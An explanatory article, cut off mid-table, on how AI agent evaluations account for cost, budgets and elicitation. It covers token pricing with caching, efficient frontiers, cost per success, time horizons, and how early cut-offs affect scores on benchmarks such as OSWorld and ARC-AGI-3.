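# Cost, performance and elicitation in evaluations of AI agents

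## What are budgets, elicitation and efficient frontiers in agent evaluation?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. To repair a program, for example, an agent reads the files, runs the program, changes a line, runs it again, and at some point reports that the job is done. The scaffold, which some authors call the harness, is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and manages its memory. Evaluators measure what agents can do by giving them tasks with checkable results and counting how many they complete.

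An agent's score depends on its budget and on elicitation as well as on the model. The budget is the limit evaluators set on what the agent may use for each task, measured in dollars, hours, turns or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through the choice of prompt, tools and settings or through further training. Evaluators can't tell from a poor score alone whether the agent was incapable, ran out of budget or struggled with a clumsy setup. For a fair comparison, they therefore look at cost and success together, usually through the efficient frontier, which consists of the setups whose success rate no other setup matches at a lower cost or exceeds at the same cost.

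### One agent on one task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave agents a task that takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. The agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. The study comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and most of the models tested ran in a very simple scaffold.

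A run in that scaffold starts with a prompt that gives the model the task and describes its tools, Python and the Bash command line. The model writes a single command, perhaps one that prints the first example file. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output, including any error messages, to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation and writes the next command, and this repeats until it submits an answer or the run reaches a preset usage limit. One complete run is called a trajectory.

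Everything the model reads at a given step is its context, which keeps growing as the agent works. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the full context every time. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, starts with about 4,100 tokens of general instructions and 8,700 tokens of tool descriptions before the task, whereas a bare scaffold with one command-line tool needs about 240. Tool outputs then add to the context. In the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues analysed, agents later used only 27% of the tokens that their tools had returned, but the rest stayed in the context.

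A long run can produce more text than the model can read at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, handled this with compaction. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with it.

After the agent submits its answer, a program scores it on most agent tasks, for example by running tests on the agent's code. For open questions, a second language model often acts as judge. The evaluator decides what happens after a wrong submission. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tasks in two ways. In one, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved, and could revise it. In the other, called oracle feedback, the agent was told whether its answer was correct and could try again if not. Oracle feedback suits cases where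 the real user would also have a reliable check, such as a test suite.

If the budget runs out first, the evaluator stops the run at what is called the cut-off. The run is normally recorded as a failure, although it shows only that the agent had not succeeded yet. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient leaves a medical study alive. The same cap may stop one attempt at a problem but not another by the same agent, because token use varies between runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Evaluators therefore repeat each task. METR now launches six runs per task, and McFadyen and colleagues used five.

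### What a run costs

Providers charge by the token, at different prices for different kinds of token. Input is what the model reads, output what it writes, including the commands it issues and the reasoning it writes out before acting. Since most of the input at each step is a repeat of the step before, providers keep a processed copy of it in a cache and charge much less for reading that copy. Park and colleagues accordingly give the price of one call to the model as a sum of four terms:

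cost = (cached input × read price) + (newly cached input × write price) + (uncached input × input price) + (output × output price)

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists prices per million tokens of $0.20 for cached input, $4 for uncached input, $5 for input newly written to a five-minute cache and $20 for output. Cached input has the lowest price, but its cost accumulates because Anthropic charges for it again on every turn.

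Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context, 500 of them written by the model, and the provider caches everything. After 100 turns the context holds 200,000 tokens, but the model has read 9.9 million tokens from the cache, because each turn re-reads all the earlier ones (2,000 tokens on the second turn, 4,000 on the third, and so on). At Opus 5.5's prices, these cache reads cost $1.98, while writing to the cache and producing the output cost $1 each, so the run costs about $4. Doubling the run to 200 turns triples the cost to about $12. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs, where cost often grew with the square of the number of tool calls and cache reads made up as much as 73% of the total.

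Using fewer tokens can therefore cost more money. If a scaffold deletes something early in the context, the provider can't reuse the cached copy of anything after it and has to process that text again, which on Opus 5.5 costs at least twenty times the cached price. *Context Has a Price* (2026) treats this as the central problem of managing an agent's memory: whether a deletion saves money depends on prices that papers seldom report.

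Agents also incur costs besides tokens. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $10 per thousand web searches, and the search results then counted as input on later turns as well. Agents that train neural networks also need chips for the training. The seven machine-learning tasks in the study by Kwa and colleagues took about 2,000 hours of computing on H100s, a data-centre chip, not counting the computing needed to run the models themselves. In a note on measures of agent ability, METR (2026) says that spending should ideally include such experiment costs. An evaluator who counts only tokens will understate the cost of an agent that runs many expensive experiments.

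So there are several possible units for a budget, and they part ways quickly.

Token budgets stay the same when prices change, but the same budget can cover different amounts of text for different models. Anthropic's newer models use a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, that produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than the old one did. The price per token also varies. In the traces that Park and colleagues studied, runs with similar amounts of context differed in cost by a factor of 1.6 to 26, depending on how many tool calls the agents had made.

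Dollars measure what a buyer cares about, but they go out of date. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, though its capabilities had not changed. They found that Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model, was on the efficient frontier for one of eight benchmarks when they counted dollars and for three when they counted tokens. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, proposes choosing the unit by purpose. Researchers who compare models over the years want a stable unit, such as compute. Somebody choosing a product wants the current price, and any proxy for it is likely to mislead.

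Wall-clock time is a separate budget from tokens or money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. A customer with a deadline and a customer with a spending limit would choose differently, and the same trajectory could fit within an hour or overrun it depending on the mode. Time is also hard to measure. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* left it out because its many parallel runs kept hitting the providers' rate limits, which would have caused delays unlike those in ordinary use. When benchmarks had published their limits in turns or hours, McFadyen and colleagues had to convert them into tokens by checking how many tokens their own agents had used by that point.

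### Task length and the time horizon

An agent's performance curve plots its score on a fixed set of tasks against the amount it is allowed to spend. The curve can be reduced to one number in several ways. For example, *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) uses the cost per successful run, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Evaluators measure the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced, by keeping the spending rule fixed and varying the length of the tasks.

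A task's length here means the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, a co-author of the study, explained on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take far longer than others, and those times should not dominate the estimate. Leaving out failed attempts is more debatable, since it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The estimate also depends heavily on who does the task. On a handful of real programming issues, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a competent newcomer two hours.

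Each run then counts as a success or a failure, and the evaluators fit a logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. h and β are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

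The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. For 80%, the expression inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a factor of five, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and, since the curve is symmetric, a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task.

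The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

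Human time is also a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the problems that experts estimated would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour. Some short tasks will therefore hit a token limit that many long ones never reach, so the limit evaluators set affects the measured time horizon. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. It also warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

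### Four configurations and a frontier

A success rate or time horizon applies to one configuration, which is a combination of model, scaffold, prompt, settings and budget. Suppose an evaluator has tested four configurations on the same tasks.

| Configuration | Average cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% |
| B | $2 | 38% |
| C | $4 | 60% |
| D | $10 | 62% |

B costs more than A and solves less, so A dominates B, and there is no reason to use B. A, C and D don't dominate one another, because each increase in cost brings a higher success rate, even if D's extra $6 adds two percentage points. These three form the efficient frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier.

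With a budget of $2 per task, the best single configuration in the table is A, which costs $1 and succeeds on 40% of tasks. An evaluator can do better by sending each task at random to A with probability 2/3 or to C with probability 1/3. The average cost is then 2/3 × $1 + 1/3 × $4 = $2, and the success rate is 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 60% = 46.7%. By changing the probabilities, the evaluator can reach any point on the straight line between A and C. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the proof, which needs only the fact that the average cost and success rate of a random mixture are the weighted averages of those of its components.

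This is why some papers, including *AI Agents That Matter*, draw the frontier as a convex hull, with straight lines between the best points, and drop any configuration that falls below a line. On that paper's coding benchmark, a plain call to GPT-4 fell below the frontier because a mixture of other agents did better for the same money. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* adds the origin of the graph as a point, because using no agent costs nothing and solves nothing.

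Mixing A and C works only when the budget is an average over many tasks, a limit that graphs tend not to show. If $2 is the ceiling for every single task, a third of the tasks in the mixture cost more than that, and the correct frontier is a staircase. Someone with only one task can't reach the point between A and C either, because they have to use one or the other.

### What weak elicitation does to the picture

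Now suppose B had a bad prompt, perhaps one that told the agent to hand in its first draft. With a better prompt, B solves 65% of the tasks at $2.50. It then dominates both C, which solves 60% at $4, and D, so only A and B remain on the frontier.

Almost all the conclusions the evaluator would have drawn from the old table are wrong. Returns seemed to flatten out above $4, and a 65% success rate seemed out of reach at any price tested. An average success rate of 50% seemed to require $2.50 per task, using an even mixture of A and C, but a mixture of A and the repaired B achieves it for $1.60. The results for C and D are as accurate as before, but the bad setup of B distorted the comparison among all four configurations.

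Attempts at better elicitation can also raise a configuration's cost with little change in performance. In tests by Park and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, easily cost twice as much as bare scaffolds with the same models while solving about as many tasks. Elicitation itself also costs money. *AI Agents That Matter* separates the fixed cost of finding a good setup from the variable cost of each run. In one of its experiments, on a question-answering benchmark, the savings from cheaper prompts covered the cost of searching for them after 1,350 tasks. A product with millions of uses would easily recover that cost, but an evaluator with a hundred tasks may never do so.

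The word "frontier" thus has three meanings, besides its use in "frontier model", which means one of the most capable models at a given time.

Sometimes it means the curve measured by running one model in one scaffold at a range of budgets. METR points out that an agent told it has a week may work differently from one told it has a day, so the score halfway through a long run may differ from the final score of a run with half the budget.

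More often it means the best curve over all the setups anyone has tried. The evaluator plots every result on one graph and keeps the highest at each cost, as in the table above.

The true frontier, which nobody observes, is the best performance that any prompt, scaffold, set of tools or way of dividing up the budget could achieve at each level of spending. In the example, it was already at least 65% for $2.50 when the evaluator was recording 38% for B, because only the prompt changed afterwards. McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit, and add that treating all models alike makes scores comparable without guaranteeing that any model has reached its best performance.

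The best curve tried can rise above the true frontier only because measurement is imperfect. With few runs per task, the highest of many scores is partly luck, and some setups accidentally give the agent an unfair advantage. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* discarded one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark because the scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

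## How is the trade-off between cost and success measured and reported?

Evaluators seldom publish an agent's whole performance curve. Most reduce it to a single number, and the choice of number can determine which agent looks better. In the example below, s(x) is the score an agent reaches when it may spend x on each task, and P and Q are two invented agents.

| Budget per task | $1 | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |
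|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 46% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Q | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 72% |

P does fairly well on very little money and then stops improving. Q starts badly, overtakes P somewhere between $4 and $8, and levels off only above $16.

### Reducing a curve to a number

Most benchmark results give the score at one fixed budget. That's enough if the score levels off well below that budget, because a somewhat different budget would have led to the same score. For an agent like Q, whose score keeps rising, the result depends on where the evaluator set the limit. Evaluators sometimes have good reason to set it low, though, because if every agent solves nearly every task with an unlimited budget, a tight one spreads the scores out again.

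To find out what an agent can do regardless of cost, evaluators can raise the budget until the score stops rising, and report that plateau. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, chose token limits high enough for success rates to level off. Deciding when a curve is flat is difficult. Q gains 15 points with every doubling of its budget up to $16, but each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, so the gain per extra dollar shrinks from 15 points at the start to under two points between $8 and $16. An evaluator who stops once another dollar adds less than two points would stop at $8 and report 55%, although Q can reach 72%. Other curves are still rising at the largest budget anyone has tried, so there is no plateau to report.

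A buyer may prefer to fix the score and ask how much an agent must spend to reach it. Studies of falling AI prices often use this measure. It works well when one agent is cheaper than another by the same factor at every score, because any target then gives the same cost ratio. It fails when an agent can't reach the target, as P can't reach 60%. This is a problem for comparisons over time, since a new model may reach scores that its predecessor couldn't reach at any price.

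Where scores keep rising with the budget, evaluators can report the returns to spending, meaning how fast they rise. With log-linear returns, each doubling adds the same number of points:

s(x) = a + b × log₂ x

Q's curve has this shape up to $16, with a = 10 and b = 15. The curve for AlphaCode, an early programming system, came close to this shape over a huge range of retries. *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor and colleagues, recounts that AlphaCode's accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, or roughly five percentage points for every tenfold increase in retries.

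With a power law, each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor:

s(x) = a × x^k

Economists call the exponent k in the power law the elasticity. If k is 0.5, four times the money doubles the score. The power law suits open-ended scores, such as how many times faster an agent can make a program run. Neither formula can hold indefinitely for a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, and some curves fit neither formula even over a short range. Returns also don't show how high the score is, so an agent may gain quickly from extra money just because it did badly without it.

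An evaluator who knows what a success is worth can weigh cost against success directly. If a solved task is worth V dollars, the agent's net value per task is the highest value that

V × s(x) − x

takes over all budgets x. Dividing the result by V turns it back into a score: the success rate at which a free agent would be just as useful. The trouble is that V differs from one buyer to the next. It may not even be constant for one buyer, because going from 95% to 100% might allow a company to stop checking the agent's work, which is worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

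### Cost per success

Cost per success needs neither a target score nor a value for V. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for someone who retries a task until an attempt succeeds. Let C be the expected cost of one attempt and R the probability that it succeeds. The first attempt costs C, and with probability 1 − R the person is back at the start. The expected total v therefore satisfies v = C + (1 − R) × v, which gives

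v = C / R

An attempt that costs $1 and works a quarter of the time leads to a cost of $4 per success.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success. If checking each answer costs $2, that belongs in C too, which raises the $4 to $12. The formula also treats the length of an attempt as fixed, although an earlier or later cut-off would change both C and R.

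Averaging over a benchmark can also distort the cost per success. Suppose an agent spends $1 per attempt on each of two tasks, and always solves one and never the other. Its average success rate is 50%, so dividing the averages gives $2 per success. But the solvable task costs $1, and no number of retries will solve the other. Erol and colleagues avoid this by computing the ratio for each problem separately. A problem that no model solves then has an infinite cost, so they allow a human expert as a fallback. With an expert who charges $50, the average cost in the example is $25.50. Small samples can also distort the estimate. An agent with a 10% chance of success fails five times in a row 59% of the time, which makes its estimated cost per success infinite.

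In these results, the best-value model depended on the kind of problem. Every model family was good at adding two-digit numbers, so the small Llama-3.1-8B was cheapest, at about 0.005 cents per problem against 1.9 cents for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students, the expected cost with an expert as the fallback was $15.33 using Llama-3.1-8B but only $2.03 using the reasoning model o3-mini.

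Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, where a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts. Three or four votes didn't lower the cost per correct answer on any of their six datasets. This follows almost directly from how the measure is defined. Three votes cost three times as much as one answer, so they lower the cost per correct answer only if they more than triple the success rate, which is impossible if a single answer is already right more than a third of the time. People mostly use voting when they can't check answers, which also means they can't retry until they succeed.

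### How crossing curves reverse a ranking

Here are all these measures for P and Q, assuming that both agents spend their full budget on every attempt.

| Measure | P | Q | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $2 | 46% | 25% | P |
| Score at $16 | 52% | 70% | Q |
| Score at the plateau | 52% | 72% | Q |
| Spending needed for 40% | $1 | $4 | P |
| Spending needed for 70% | out of reach | $16 | Q |
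| Gain per doubling, $4 to $16 | 1 point | 15 points | Q |
| Lowest cost per success | $2.50 | $8 | P |
| Net value if a success is worth $20 | $7.20 | $4 | P |
| Net value if a success is worth $100 | $46 | $54 | Q |

P is better on four rows and Q on five, so someone promoting either agent could cite a favorable row without saying anything false. The net-value rows explain the disagreement best. P has the higher net value when a success is worth less than $60, because Q's extra successes then cost more than they are worth, and Q has the higher net value above $60. P therefore suits a firm with thousands of small chores, while Q suits a laboratory with one valuable problem.

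The ranking flips because the curves cross. If P's curve were above Q's at every budget, P would beat Q on every row except possibly the gain per doubling. When two curves cross, the budget at which they cross is often more useful than any score. The expenditure horizon applies the same idea to an agent and a person. It is the budget up to which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money.

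### Simple retries against complex agents

In 2024, researchers developing agents mostly competed on accuracy alone. *AI Agents That Matter* started the push for evaluations that control for cost. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three prominent agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. All three agents run model-written code on the example tests supplied with each problem and respond when it fails. LDB debugs the code, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores alternative solutions.

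The researchers compared them with three much simpler methods:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times, until its code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
- Escalation begins with a cheap model and moves up through three more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4, whenever the code fails a test.

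The table shows averages over five runs, at the prices of April 2024.

| Agent | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
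| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the accuracy of the best version of LDB at well under half the cost. Another version of LDB was slightly cheaper than warming but less accurate. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems, and on average it did no better than a single call to GPT-4. None of the papers that introduced these agents reported cost as a headline result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with these simple methods on HumanEval.

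The argument for controlling for cost applies even to researchers who don't care about money. Retrying alone can raise accuracy, so a higher score doesn't show that a new design has added anything. To credit planning or debugging with an improvement, researchers have to compare the agent with plain retries at a similar cost.

HumanEval is an easy setting for retries because its problems come with example tests, so the program can stop once its code passes them. Escalation scored below GPT-4 partly because a cheap model's code sometimes passed these tests but failed the hidden ones used for scoring. In the 2025 journal version, Kapoor and colleagues also note that o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o with retries even after accounting for the computation used. The comparison therefore showed that several 2024 scaffolds weren't worth their price on HumanEval, but not whether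 such methods help on harder tasks.

### What published frontiers show

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which Kapoor and colleagues published in October 2025, extended cost reporting to nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The team tested nine models in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total.

The most expensive run was on the efficient frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, so on the other eight a cheaper run did at least as well. On average, less than a third of the models tested were on a benchmark's frontier. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

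Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven of the nine benchmarks, ahead of GPT-5 and the low-effort version of o4-mini with four each. This count favours cheap models, because the leaderboard's frontier starts from zero cost and zero success and so always includes the agent with the most successes per dollar, however few tasks it solves. (That agent also has the lowest cost per success, if this is calculated as average cost divided by average success.) Gemini 2.0 Flash had a large advantage because its price was $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1.

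Counting tokens instead of dollars removes that advantage, which helped Opus 4.1, and makes it easier to distinguish efficiency from low prices. On six of the nine benchmarks, accuracy was higher where agents used more tokens, so the better results mostly didn't come from greater efficiency.

*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) added time to the comparison. It ran computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard, on identical virtual machines. Timing began when the agent received its instruction and ended when it finished or hit a limit, so it excluded machine setup.

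One evaluation tested 56 configurations on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. Claude Opus 5 at low effort scored 87.6% in an average of 86 seconds per task, and GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% in 90 seconds. Astra's highest setting scored 91.6% but took 127 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched that score in about the same time, and it cost $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71. A chart of score against time would therefore show the two as equals, although Astra cost more than six times as much.

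On the harder tasks of OSWorld 2.0, where the team ran 21 configurations, the choice depended more on whether the buyer wanted to save time or money. Every configuration on the time frontier used GPT-6 Astra, which at high effort scored 75.0% in about 15 minutes and cost $7.39 per task. The cost frontier also included Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 59.9% for $2.91, and Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 34.0% for an estimated $0.39. No model with downloadable weights was on either frontier for either benchmark. One of them, Kimi K3, matched Astra's high-effort score on OSWorld 2.0 but took 4.4 times as long per task.

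The effort level beyond which scores stopped improving much also varied with task difficulty. On OSWorld, going from low to medium effort roughly doubled the cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash and added nothing to its score. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, the same change raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%, while going from medium to high effort added only 0.2 points and cost 72% more. An evaluator who picked low effort based on the OSWorld results would have chosen the wrong setting for OSWorld 2.0.

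When charts like these join several results for one model, the line isn't quite the performance curve s(x). Evaluators usually vary the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, and record what each run costs, rather than setting a series of budgets. Spending can therefore fall as effort rises. When Aggarwal and colleagues moved an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium effort, its score on OSWorld rose from 33.6% to 57.6% while the average time per task fell from 492 to 268 seconds. The model wrote more than twice as many tokens but needed only 32.5 steps instead of 56, because it repeated fewer actions that didn't work.

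### One model at several points on the chart

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes one of the best-known charts of score against cost. Each point on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows a system's score and cost per task, and a line connects one model's results at different reasoning levels. These lines typically flatten as the reasoning level rises.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. Its score already accounts for how efficiently the agent uses actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an agent's score for a level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the agent needed, squared and capped at one. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. The score doesn't count thinking between actions, so only the cost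 figures reveal whether an agent deliberates at length before every move.

On ARC-AGI-3, changing the setup has changed a model's score more than most model upgrades do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings of its own API that kept the reasoning and summarised old context, and it scored 38.3%. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's first score but below its second.

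François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepted such settings if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, but ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark. He conceded that allowing these settings makes comparisons between companies less even, but thought it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The gap remained with later models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard harness that lets the model carry notes forward. EconoTimes reported in October that Astra had reached 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a provider adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). From the standard result alone, a reader would have concluded that more than a third of the available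 score was still beyond GPT-6 Astra.

A low price can mislead in the same way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho with a score of 100% for $2,986, about a ninth of what the standard Astra run cost. But Tycho played the public demonstration games and Astra played a semi-private set, so the two results shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but the same problem affects other frontiers, since each point usually represents one scaffold and one group of settings. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, two combinations of model and scaffold scored within two percentage points of each other on a web-browsing benchmark, at total costs of $171 and $1,577. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 61.8% when called directly and 75.6% inside the Codex scaffold, which took about twice as long. At medium effort,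 calling the model directly was both faster and more accurate. Testing each scaffold at only one setting would have misled readers about which was better.

Evaluators know this, but filling in the missing points is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of that web-browsing benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000. The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, records the cost of running models on software tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that each of these cost figures covers one pass with one configuration, whereas a team improving an agent has to pay again after every change to the prompt, scaffold or model.

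High costs also discourage repeated runs, without which it's hard to know whether a small gain along the frontier is real. Over five repetitions on OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra's low-effort score varied by about 1.8 points around its average of 90.8%. The best score on that frontier, 91.6%, is 0.8 points above that average. On a set of 50 tasks, one task counts for two percentage points.

Plots of success against cost leave out some costs. A web agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details online both score zero, as Kapoor and colleagues note, although the leak may cost the user far more than the whole run. The way questions are presented also affects the measured cost. On NovelQA, which tests whether models can answer questions about long novels, GPT-4 was about 68% accurate both when it read the whole book, at a total cost of $100, and when it read only passages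 selected by a search, at $53. But the model receives all the questions about a book at once, whereas readers tend to ask one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that rereading the book for each question would have raised the $100 to about $2,590.

Price changes can also change which models are on the frontier, without any new test. When one company cuts its prices, only its own results become cheaper, which can put one of its models on the frontier or push a rival's off it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the numbers of input and output tokens along with the dollar cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. Many papers don't provide enough information for that. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) cites an audit that found that many reports on agent benchmarks leave out important details of the harness, the cost of running the model or the handling of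 failures.

For long agent runs, input and output totals are also not enough to calculate the cost, because cached input has its own price. In the earlier example of a 100-turn run on Claude Opus 5.5, the model read 9.9 million tokens from the cache for about $2. Someone who knew only the input total and applied the ordinary input price would estimate nearly $40 for those tokens.

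## Do early cut-offs understate what agents can do?

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators usually stop agents early and count unfinished tasks as failures. Some of those runs would have succeeded with more tokens. To find out how many, McFadyen and colleagues gave agents far larger budgets than usual and recorded when each success came.

McFadyen and colleagues found it hard to establish what budgets agents are usually given. They reviewed 61 publications and leaderboards that report results on the benchmarks they used, and 69% didn't state a token budget, 77% a time limit, or 93% a cap on turns. Readers of most published scores therefore can't tell whether an agent was unable to do a task or was cut off before it could finish.

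### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All ran in the same simple scaffold at a high reasoning setting, and each attempted every task ten times, five with oracle feedback and five without. The researchers added existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which had five runs per task, all with oracle feedback. These results covered a partly different set of models, bringing the total to twelve.

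| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Most tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Technical jobs on the command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
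| Cyber CTFs | Self-contained security exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company network | 1 | 100 million |

Context compaction allowed runs to continue well past the limit of the model's context window. In the main experiment, agents could also revise and resubmit their answers up to 999 times. To avoid paying for repetition, the researchers had a second model compare the submissions and end the run if three in a row were effectively the same. This rule also acted as a cut-off, and on some benchmarks it ended far more runs than the token limit did.

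### The cumulative curve and the plateau test

For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The cumulative curve y(t) is the share of all runs that had succeeded within t tokens.

Suppose an agent has five runs at a task. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and two never do. The curve then stands at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. One set of long runs gives an estimate for every smaller budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to pay for separate runs at each one. (HealthBench awards partial credit, so there the curve uses the best score each run achieved.)

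To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The numerator is the gain in percentage points between half the cap and the full cap. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain per doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 64% at 5 million tokens to 65% at 10 million, g is 1/0.301, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat when g was below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points, so the curve in this example would count as still rising.

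With small samples, a single run can change the result substantially. Each model had 60 FrontierMath runs with oracle feedback and 60 without. One success in the second half of the token budget adds 1.7 percentage points to one of those curves and makes g about 5.5. Even on SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs per curve, two late successes would push g above 1. A flat result on FrontierMath is also weak evidence, because even if none of 60 independent runs succeeds late, the true rate of late success could still be as high as 5%.

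### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers compared scores at the largest budget in common use with scores at their own caps for the five benchmarks in the main experiment. The gains below are averages over the six models, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
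|---|---|---|---|---|
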